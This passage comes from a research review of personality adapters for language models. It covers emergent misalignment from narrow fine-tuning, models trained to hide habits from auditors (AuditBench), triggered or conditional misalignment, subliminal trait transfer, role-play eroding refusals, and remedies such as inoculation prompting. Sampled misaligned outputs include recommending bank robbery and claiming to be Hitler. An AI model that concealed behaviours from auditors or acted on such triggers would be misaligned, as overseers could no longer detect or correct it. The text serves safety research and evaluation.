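| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The top five heads clearly matter more than random ones, and restoring them did not make the answers less coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also transferred the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, the transferred outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers, so the heads seem to serve a similar function in all three models.

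The five heads are only part of the mechanism. When Haseeb and Tahir put all five into the original model together, its activations moved along the misalignment direction about half the way to those of the finance and sports models, and only about a fifth of the way to those of the medical model. The medical model also improved least in the table.

The evidence is also narrow, since each percentage comes from 144 answers to nine questions. The medical model wrote all the example answers that defined the directions, and all three adapters started from the same model, so another model or training run might use different heads. Haseeb and Tahir tested general ability on 30 mathematics questions. Restoring the heads changed each score by at most one question, but a test this small can rule out only severe damage.

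Patching the five heads leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged and requires the original model to run beside it, supplying those heads' outputs at every token. A head's output can differ from the original because its own weights changed or because it receives different input from earlier layers, and patching reverses both effects. Deleting the adapter's update to those five heads would reverse only the change in their weights. That would be a simpler repair, but these results don't show how well it would work.

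### A trait that shows in almost every matrix

The persona-curvature project's notes on its 134 adapters for Qwen3.5-4B contain some evidence suggesting that the weight changes are not confined to a small part of the model. The notes are unreviewed, but no reviewed study covers nearly as many traits.

*Module holography* (2026) tests whether a single matrix reveals which kind of trait an adapter was trained on. It used 100 adapters, each trained on an adjective that belongs to one of the Big Five factors. For each of the 248 adapted matrices, a classifier predicted the factor from that matrix's update alone. Accuracy averaged 64%, against 20% for chance, and ranged from 43% to 74% across matrices. A classifier using all 248 matrices reached 76%, so the matrices contain mostly the same information about the trait. The script that produced these numbers is missing, so nobody can check exactly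 how they were calculated.

The result shows where someone can detect a trait in the weight updates, but does not show which updates cause it. Training adjusts every adapted matrix using the same errors on the same examples, so each update could contain recognisable information about the training data even if most updates contributed nothing to the behaviour. A causal test would measure the trait in the model's answers after deleting the update to one matrix at a time, and again after keeping one update and deleting the rest.

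The classifier may also be detecting vocabulary more than personality. The project had earlier trained 100 adapters for a smaller model, and *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* reports that the arrangement of those adapters gave no more information about the traits than the training text did. A warm constitution and a cold one lead to different words in the training data, and the weight updates may reflect only that difference.

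An adapter's presence can be detectable in many parts of a model even when only a small circuit causes the change in behaviour. In the three-part example, any component after M that reads the residual stream could reveal that the adapter is attached, but only M and Q produce the extra warmth.

Another difficulty is that all the adapters and prompts move activations partly in one common direction. *What the adapters do to activations* compares each first-stage adapter with its constitution, used as a system prompt on the original model. At layer 16, the adapter and the prompt moved the activations by about the same distance. The average cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.60 when the adapter and prompt were for the same trait, and still 0.34 when they were for different traits.

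Someone who compares an adapted model with the original and traces the largest difference might therefore find this shared shift instead of the trait. In the notes, comparisons between traits avoid this problem by first subtracting the average shift over all traits. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction has a similar weakness, because misaligned and aligned answers may also differ in content and style. They trained a fourth model on harmless medical advice, but used it for only a few checks.

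The same notes show that the adapters moved activations only about a quarter as far as the prompts did on the tokens of the user's message, but equally far on the tokens of the reply. A search that examined only the user's message would miss most of what these adapters do.

Reading a trait from the weights can still be useful for inspection. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) introduces a "weight lens", which needs neither the training data nor labelled adapters. It takes the updates to the matrices that write to the residual stream and measures how strongly they point towards each word in the model's vocabulary. In 30 models with hidden traits, the right word ranked at or near the top of 12,688 English words. The lens should work best when a trait has a name and the adapter makes that name more likely, as in those models. The closest matches to Wang and colleagues' vector for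 Tokyo were unrelated fragments, which suggests that this condition will not always hold.

### Finding a location and choosing where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that, for factual knowledge, the best place to edit a behaviour is not necessarily the place that causes it.

Earlier researchers had located facts by causal tracing. They gave a model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", added noise to the representation of "Space Needle" until the model no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored the clean activations in one place at a time. They treated the places where this brought back the answer as the location of the fact. These places tended to be feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, so researchers edited those layers to change facts.

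Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The two were essentially unrelated, and edits often succeeded at layers where tracing had found little. The team then tried several variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped predict success in one variant, but even there the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

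In the three-part example, someone could bring the warmth back from 9 to 5 by restoring M or by making P write −1 instead of 3. Tracing the adapter's effect would never identify P, but editing P works just as well because it writes to the same sum. The residual stream allows many such edits.

Hase and colleagues studied single facts and edits to single feed-forward matrices, so their numbers may not apply to traits or attention heads. Their argument still applies: a causal map shows which components produce a behaviour now, but finding where to change it requires an editing experiment.

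Two of the studies above include experiments of this kind, and localisation helped in both. Before any training, Zuo and colleagues ablated each block of the original model by setting its output to zero, then chose to adapt the layers where this changed the prediction most. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, rank-16 adapters on 8 of the 28 layers averaged 59.1% on eight tests of common-sense reasoning, compared with 56.9% for adapters on every layer. On the larger Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the average gain over three runs was half a point or less.

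They also compared ways of choosing layers in a 36-layer model trained on Chinese instructions. They reported perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Number of layers adapted | Chosen by ablation | Random | First layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.05 | 24.62 | 21.06 | 24.86 |
| 12 | 12.32 | 16.42 | 14.06 | 15.00 |
| 28 | 6.97 | 7.30 | 6.55 | 8.04 |
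| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Choosing layers by ablation worked best when adapting 12 layers. With 4 layers, it did no better than taking the first four, and with 28 it did slightly worse than taking the first 28. Adapting every layer gave the lowest perplexity. The method looks useful when only a few layers can be adapted, but the results don't suggest that the skill is located in the layers it selects.

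Izawa and colleagues compared places to add a persona vector. Because strong steering ruins the text, they calculated the average trait score each method could reach while keeping coherence above 80 out of 100. For the humorous persona on Qwen, steering only the style modulation heads reached 60.7, while the usual method, adding the vector to the residual stream after the feed-forward layer, reached 17.8. The heads were the best place in 20 of 24 comparisons, which covered strengthening and suppressing six personas in Qwen and Llama. The exceptions in Llama were strengthening the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas.

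This is the best evidence that locating a persona can improve control over it, but it concerns vectors added while the model runs. Repairing an adapter requires changing its weights, and the heads that respond best to an added vector may not be those where deleting part of an adapter would help most.

In the same experiments, steering changed MMLU accuracy by no more than half a percent for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the generated text was incoherent. A model can evidently still choose the right multiple-choice answer when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph, so an edit may do serious damage without changing the score on a standard benchmark like MMLU.

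### What a sparse autoencoder may miss

A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model can be bad at reconstructing what an adapter adds, so an auditor who prefers to search its existing features for a trait may miss it.

In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K trained adapters for Gemma-2-9B on general instructions, not on personality. He recorded the difference between the adapted and original activations and passed it through existing autoencoders for six layers. Their reconstruction errors ranged from 1.13 to 2.46, worse than the error of 1 from always returning zero. New autoencoders trained on the differences had errors between 0.34 and 0.65 on text outside their training data.

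This is a reason not to rely on the old features alone, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The old autoencoders were trained to reconstruct complete activations, and a difference between two activations is unlike anything in their training data. They could fail to reconstruct it even if the adapter had only made familiar features stronger or weaker. A fairer test would run an old autoencoder on the complete activations of both models and compare which features are active.

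The geometric evidence that the adapter's features are new is also weaker than it looks. Prasanth K matched each new feature with the most similar of 16,384 old ones and found an average cosine similarity of 0.071. Matching random directions the same way in a space of 3,584 dimensions would give about 0.067, not the value of about zero that he uses for comparison. The main directions of the new and old features met at an average angle of 74°, close to the roughly 77° expected for two random sets of the same size.

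The new features are therefore barely closer to the old ones than random directions are. The adapter may write in new directions, or many of the new autoencoder's features may never have been trained properly and stayed close to their random starting values. Only 10 to 42 of the 16,384 features were active on a typical token in the layers he describes. Comparing only the features that are often active would help decide between these explanations.

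### Keeping only the strongest part of an update

A different way to inspect an adapter is to simplify it. Singular value decomposition writes any weight difference as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece maps one input direction, v, to one output direction, u, with strength σ. Truncating the difference to rank one keeps only the first piece for each matrix. Baines and colleagues' trait adapters kept their traits after this kind of reduction. If an adapter contains two behaviours of different strength, truncation might also separate them.

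Safety researchers tried this on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden habits, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Its developers installed each habit with an adapter, then trained the model not to admit to it. The safety researchers reduced every update to rank one, attached the result to the original model, and asked it 15 general questions about unusual tendencies. Another model read the answers and made ten guesses about the habit, and the attempt succeeded if at least one was right.

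The model that favours Anthropic researchers gave a bland reply about hedging too much with its full adapter, but with the rank-one version it gave the reply that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations. Success rates were between 85% and 98% for models trained on documents describing their habit, but between 18% and 38% for models trained on example conversations.

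The mathematics doesn't guarantee the hoped-for explanation, that the strongest piece contains the habit and the weaker pieces contain the training to conceal it. The decomposition sorts pieces by strength, and training need not put each behaviour in its own piece. The difference between the two groups may also have a simpler cause. Even before the concealment training, the models trained on documents admitted to their habits 59% of the time and the others only 10.5%. If truncation only undoes the concealment, it can't make a model describe a habit it could never describe.

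A model that had learned 52 hidden quirks was harder to inspect. These quirks, such as adding decimal places to whole numbers, supposedly please a reward model. The method identified none of them at rank one, and three of them at ranks two and three. An auditor who doesn't know how many behaviours an adapter contains would therefore have to try several ranks.

Trait adapters learn mostly from example replies and conversations, so they resemble the group on which the method worked badly. But Maiya and colleagues' second stage includes texts in which the model describes itself, which might make their personas easier to detect.

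These experiments isolate a behaviour so that someone can see it, which is not the same as removing it. To remove a habit, an engineer would do the opposite and subtract only the strongest piece from the fine-tuned model:

W = W₀ + ΔW − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

Editing out a habit requires the original weights or the adapter file. The engineer would also have to show that the habit is gone and that everything useful in the fine-tuning remains. The AuditBench experiment tested neither. Removing the strongest piece of the weight change could also remove part of what the adapter was supposed to do, and the weaker pieces left behind might be enough to bring the habit back.

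## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Developers can't deliberately remove an unwanted behaviour from an adapter until they know it is there, and it is hard to detect when it has no obvious connection with the training data. Emergent misalignment is the extreme case, because the model gives harmful answers on subjects absent from the training data. This would be a serious failure in a trait adapter, which is meant to change only the intended trait.

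### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 Python programming requests, each answered with code that contains a security flaw. The answers never mention the flaw or express a harmful intention. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

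The standard test has eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. A judge model scores each answer, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o, 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that Betley and colleagues trained with a rank-32 adapter.

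*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also describes two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests.

The teaching control is the more informative one, because the model trained on exactly the same code and only the reason for writing it changed. Betley and colleagues suggested that giving flawed code to someone who didn't ask for it implies malice, and that the model learned the malice along with the code.

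### A harmful character inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this malice in the model's activations in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025; published at ICLR 2026). They first checked whether insecure code was a special case. They had GPT-4o write bad advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong version of each answer. Training another copy of GPT-4o on any of these datasets made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. One model trained on the bad car advice put robbing a bank first in a list of ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

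A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. The effect also appeared when the reasoning model o3-mini was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for wrong answers and no examples to imitate. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. New characters, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy persona", appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

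To find the representation, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and compared its 2.1 million features before and after training on bad data. From the thousand features that rose most, they chose the ten that best produced misaligned answers when added to the original model. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison.

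These results suggest how narrow training could change behaviour broadly. Pretraining, the initial training on a huge collection of text, teaches a model to imitate many characters, including harmful ones. A harmful character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening it reduces the loss on examples of bad advice. The strengthened character then also influences answers to unrelated questions.

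The subtraction result is the strongest evidence, because the team had selected the features for their effects when added. But more than one feature is involved. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas a feature for sarcasm produced factual errors. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found other features that become less active during the harmful training, and increasing the activity of some of them re-aligned the models. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve losing part of the usual assistant character as well as gaining a harmful one.

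To test the idea on open models, Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, then removed its misaligned direction from the activations as it ran. Misaligned answers fell from about 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction changed little. The directions varied with the training data. Repeated training runs on insecure code gave directions with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, but the similarity between the code and medical directions was only 0.27, and no other pair among four datasets exceeded 0.12. "The misaligned persona" is better understood as a loose family of characters, although Haseeb and Tahir found attention heads that mattered in all three of their misaligned models.

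### Whether low rank is the cause

Many of the open-model experiments used LoRA, so the adapter itself might cause the broad misalignment. Cundy (2025) makes this argument in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, written for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. The argument assumes that the original model already contains a misaligned persona that favours insecure code, and that a low-rank update is too constrained to build a new feature for writing such code. The adapter would then reduce its loss most effectively by strengthening the persona. Misalignment should therefore peak at an intermediate rank, because a very small adapter should learn almost nothing and a very large one should learn the task itself.

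Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds per rank. The loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as rank increased, so larger adapters learned the task better. Average misalignment was low at the lowest ranks, peaked near rank 50 and then fell at higher ranks.

The shape fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak, as Cundy acknowledges. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and two questions, one about a wish and one about making a quick buck, produced most of the effect. Some other questions followed different patterns. At the five ranks above 192, Cundy stored the model's weights at 4-bit precision because of memory limits, which could explain part of the fall at high rank. The models that learned the task best also answered more often in code, which the judge usually marks as incoherent, and incoherent answers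 don't count as misaligned. Some misalignment also persisted at the highest ranks, where the hypothesis predicts almost none.

Memory limits also ruled out full fine-tuning, which would have been the clearest comparison. Drake and Eberstadt made that comparison using the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-32B and the same insecure code. The figures are percentages.

| Rank of the adapter | Misaligned answers, out of all answers | Misaligned answers, out of coherent prose answers |
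|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Full fine-tuning of the instruction-tuned model gave 0.3%. The last column leaves out answers written in code, so the decrease at higher ranks isn't just because the models wrote less prose.

The results support Cundy's broad claim that rank matters for insecure code, but misalignment peaked at a different rank. The smallest adapter caused the most misalignment on this model, so a single direction per matrix is evidently enough to bring out a harmful persona. In the versions with 7 and 14 billion weights, there was no peak, and misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

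Emergent misalignment also occurs without adapters, so low rank cannot be its general cause. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after good medical advice. The 7-billion-weight model reached about 24%. They also describe OpenAI's experiments as full fine-tuning, and in those experiments even training on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o.

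They propose that the outcome depends on the capacity of the update and how far the task is from the model's harmful persona. Bad medical advice is close to the persona, so training on it brings out the persona whatever the method. Insecure code is further away, at least for Qwen, so training on it brings out the persona only when the update has too little capacity to learn the task separately. This would reconcile the results, but their direct measure of distance predicted the outcomes poorly. Raising an adapter's rank may reduce the risk with some data, but offers no guarantee.

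### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it, whereas the training data that led to misalignment contained something bad. Blank and colleagues traced animal preferences passed on in this way to steering vectors.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies when this happens. As in Blank and colleagues' experiments, a teacher model told to love a certain animal writes lists of numbers. The researchers fine-tune a student model on 10,000 answers containing only numbers, then ask it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

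The results below are the percentages of answers that mention a wolf, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher that loves wolves. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. During training, the student had Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud.

| Rank of the adapter | Tested with the same system prompt | Tested with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
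| 8 | 20.8 | 12.9 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.9 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 10.7 |

The preference is strongest at a middle rank and, according to Nief and colleagues, disappears with full fine-tuning. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, while a love of dolphins never transferred. These results are closer to the pattern Cundy predicted than any of the results from the misalignment experiments.

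The second column shows how much the preference depends on the system prompt. Most of the preference remained when the researchers switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt, and most of it vanished when they switched the adapter off only there. The adapter had tied the preference for wolves to a word that appeared in every training example, so a test without that word would have found almost no preference.

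The word "artifact" in the title overstates the evidence. Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent transfer with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models. The open-model results show that LoRA's settings can determine whether a trait transfers, but they don't establish that transfer requires LoRA.

Teacher models also write the training data for many trait adapters. An adapter may therefore learn something else from the teacher even if someone reads the data and finds only the intended trait.

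### Playing a role and refusing harmful requests

Role-play training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on 95 characters from RoleBench, a collection of in-character dialogues, and tested each model on the harmful requests in AdvBench. The average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The role-play score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32.

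Zhao and colleagues report that the loss of safety was larger for more villainous characters. But a friendly character did not guarantee safety. In one example, the model used the playful tone of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda* and the source of the paper's title, to justify a harmful answer.

The average drop of 24 points is hard to attribute to the characters, because earlier studies found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. A control model trained on similar dialogues with no particular character would show how much of the drop comes from fine-tuning alone. The differences between roles are better evidence that the characters matter, since the same procedure produced all 95 models. But the villains' training data may contain more harmful dialogue, which could weaken refusals whether or not the model learned the character.

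This problem also occurs without adapters. When Zhao and colleagues trained all the weights on ten of the roles, Llama's refusal rate on AdvBench fell to 76.40%. The rate fell much less for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 99.04% to 88.19%, and for Gemma-2-9B-IT, from 99.42% to 93.12%.

Whether the change counts as a leak depends on what the trainer wanted, as with the low-agreeableness adapter. The trainer might expect a convincing villain to agree to a crime in a story, but a user who asks the villain for real instructions still gets them. A role adapter therefore needs a specification of where the role-play should stop.

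### Why a broad change may be easier to learn

A model trained on insecure code could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. To see why it might not, suppose that an adapter adds g(x)v to the residual stream, where v is a direction for a harmful character and g(x) is a gate that depends on the input x. There are two ways to fit the training data:

- broad: g(x) = 1 for every input
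- narrow: g(x) = 1 for programming requests and 0 for everything else

Every training example is a programming request, so the narrow and broad solutions have the same loss. The narrow solution also requires the adapter to learn to recognise programming requests, which nothing in the data rewards. The broad solution is a steering vector, which adapters learn readily, as earlier sections showed.

This account predicts that adding ordinary examples will make the model more likely to learn the gate. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on such mixtures, using recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. Fish dishes made up 20% of the total. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked about making a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% were misaligned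 when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same thing when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 seemed almost completely aligned in the standard test. When told to write their answers inside a Python template, they gave misaligned answers 22.3% and 31.2% of the time, respectively. The harmful behaviour was still broad, but it appeared mainly in response to certain kinds of prompt. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment.

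The gate explains why the change spreads to other inputs, but not why v should represent a harmful character instead of something specific to insecure code. One possible reason is that the character fits the data better. Drake and Eberstadt cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which the broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one. Their own measurements also support this. Moving the original Qwen model slightly in its misaligned direction reduced the loss on insecure code, while moving it in a random direction had no effect. But the misaligned direction also reduced the loss on secure code by about 70% as much, so most of the benefit may be unrelated to security flaws.

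In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether training would settle on a narrower solution. They found no strong runs that were better aligned in general and had a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that changing the schedule won't be enough to keep a behaviour narrow, although a narrow solution may still exist.

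### The persona selection model

The persona selection model turns these ideas into a general theory of language models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theory as follows: pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, and later training brings out one of them. An assistant's personality would then be one of the characters the model could already simulate. Narrow training would change which character appears, because each example is evidence about which character is speaking.

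The theory explains the teaching control in the insecure-code experiment well. Someone who gives flawed code to students who ask for it is probably a teacher, while someone who gives it to an unsuspecting client probably isn't. The theory would also explain why villainous roles have worse side effects than kind ones.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the claim that the characters exist before the assistant does. They extracted persona vectors, the trait-steering vectors introduced in the first section, for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors taken from early pretraining could still steer the finished assistant. Evil reached its full strength within about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

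This is good evidence that directions for some traits exist early and survive later training. It is weaker evidence for the theory as a whole, because a direction that makes text more evil doesn't have to be part of a complete character. The model could have learned each trait separately from different kinds of text.

Conditional misalignment also complicates the idea that training selects one character, since the same model behaves like a different character when the prompt mentions fish. The theory can allow a different choice for each context, but that makes it harder to refute. A love of wolves that depends on the word "Qwen" is even harder to describe as a choice of character. To predict an adapter's side effects, the theory would have to specify in advance which behaviours belong together. Researchers could test this by asking people which other traits they expect from whoever wrote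 the training examples, then checking whether the adapter produces those traits more often than others.

### Proposed remedies and what they cost

#### Screening data with persona vectors

Developers can use persona vectors to check training examples before training on them. An example that moves the model's activations strongly towards "evil" or "sycophantic" is a candidate for removal, even if its text looks harmless. Developers have to extract a vector for each trait they are worried about, so the check won't find traits that nobody thought of. Removing examples can also remove part of what the adapter was supposed to learn.

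Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence that activations can reveal a problem before behaviour does. They mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. The toxic persona feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, but misaligned answers did not appear until the proportion reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. They measured the feature after training, so the result supports using it as an early warning about a trained model but does not test screening.

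#### Steering during training

Preventive steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait while the model trains and removes it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that if the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't need to change in that direction to fit the data.

Drake and Eberstadt found support for this reasoning by doing the reverse, subtracting the misaligned direction while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. The weights then had to change further to fit the data, and after the steering was removed, the model gave misaligned answers 49.7% of the time instead of 24.2%. Subtracting a random direction did not raise the rate. A developer who gets the sign wrong can therefore roughly double the rate of misaligned answers.

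Drake and Eberstadt also tried blocking the misaligned direction completely while training an adapter on insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they blocked a random direction, and the model kept most of its tendency to write insecure code. They conclude that removing the direction works for insecure code but can backfire for medical advice. However, the medical experiment subtracted the direction instead of blocking it, and used a model of a different size. Blocking the direction during medical training would show whether the data or the operation made the difference.

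#### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the bad behaviour to the prompts during training and removes it afterwards. Tan and colleagues introduced the method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and left it out when they tested the model. Because the instruction accounts for the bad answers, training is less likely to make the model malicious in general. This single instruction almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

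Drake and Eberstadt got a similar result by describing the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero. But the share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from about 28% to 10%, so in this case inoculation suppressed much of the narrow behaviour too.

The method also works on harmless traits, so it is relevant to personality adapters. In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief while asking for brevity. When tested without that request, the model kept almost all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. But a prompt that asks for too much of a trait can leave the model with less of it than it had before training.

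The main drawback of inoculation is that the behaviour may return when something in the prompt resembles the inoculation instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that includes 90 harmless-looking facts matching Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. When asked its name in the answer format used for those facts, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculating it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of the ten models they trained. When they put the instruction back in the prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Instructing the models never to adopt an unexpected character also brought the Hitler persona back in some of them.

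*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts that bring back suppressed behaviour most strongly produce activations close to those produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicts how strongly a prompt brings the behaviour back better than its wording does, so it can be used to find such prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) still calls inoculation the leading defence against emergent misalignment. This is a reason to train adapters with inoculation and then test them with prompts similar to the inoculation prompt.

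#### Training on good examples afterwards

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, although that model still wrote insecure code more often.

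Some of the misalignment can survive as conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues tested a GPT-4o model after training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation and found it almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. With the Python template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The remaining misalignment was small, but a standard evaluation would probably have missed it.

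#### Staying close to the original model

The last approach adds a penalty for departing from the original model. Penalising every change equally can prevent the model from learning the intended task. When Drake and Eberstadt strongly penalised the size of the weight changes, the model stopped writing insecure code altogether. Their experiment can't show whether the penalty prevents misalignment, because full fine-tuning on that data hadn't caused any.

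Zhao and colleagues' method, SaRFT, applies the penalty more selectively. For each training answer y to a prompt x, it compares the answer's likelihood under three versions of the starting model: one with no system prompt (π₀), one told to play the role, and one told to play the role and ignore safety.

role score = log [ π_role(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

unsafe score = log [ π_unsafe(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

An answer goes into a "harmful" subset if its unsafe score is higher than its role score. Training teaches the role as usual, but on this subset it also penalises the model for departing from the original model's probabilities for possible answers. The percentages below are average refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests, after full fine-tuning on ten roles.

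| Model | Original | Ordinary role-play training | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.1 | 73.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.3 | 81.3 | 92.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 98.1 | 91.4 | 95.2 |

SaRFT improves safety while keeping role-play scores within 0.3 points of those from ordinary training. It requires extra computation and a description of unsafe behaviour written in advance. The models still refuse these requests less often than they did originally. Resistance to jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) varies by model. Llama resisted 78.8% of them before training, 46.1% after ordinary role-play training and 62.5% after SaRFT. The other two models resisted more after SaRFT than before training, with Qwen rising from 45.6% to 54.5% and Gemma from 30.4% to 39.5%.

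### Tests to run before calling an adapter contained

Developers should test a trait adapter on the open questions used for emergent misalignment, even if its training data looks harmless. The number of answers matters because misaligned answers can be very rare. If 2% of a model's answers are misaligned, about the rate in Cundy's experiment, a sample of 100 answers has a 13% chance of containing none. Even if none of 800 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate could be almost 0.4% (at 95% confidence). Developers should report the number of incoherent answers and give separate results for each question, since an average can hide a problem that appears in only one or two questions.

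The tests then need to include the same questions in contexts that resemble the training data. For a tutoring adapter, that would mean asking about money, power and personal problems in the middle of a lesson, with the system prompt and answer format used in training. If the developer used inoculation, the tests should include the inoculation prompt, paraphrases of it, its opposite, and harmless instructions that share some of its words. The wolf experiment is a reason to vary even the default system prompt.

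Developers should separately test how the adapter responds to harmful requests, both in ordinary conversation and when addressed to the character. The test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that an adapter that refuses everything doesn't pass. If a teacher model wrote the training data, developers should also check whether the adapter has picked up the teacher's other preferences and habits, including ones that never appear in the text.

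Each of these tests should compare the adapter with the original model and with a control adapter, at every strength and in every combination that users can choose. The tests should also cover several training runs, because models trained in the same way can behave differently. In the Hitler experiment, a prompt to be funny when role-playing had no effect on some of the inoculated models, while others trained in the same way claimed to be Hitler 90% of the time. A developer who trains several copies to measure this variation still has to test the copy they release.
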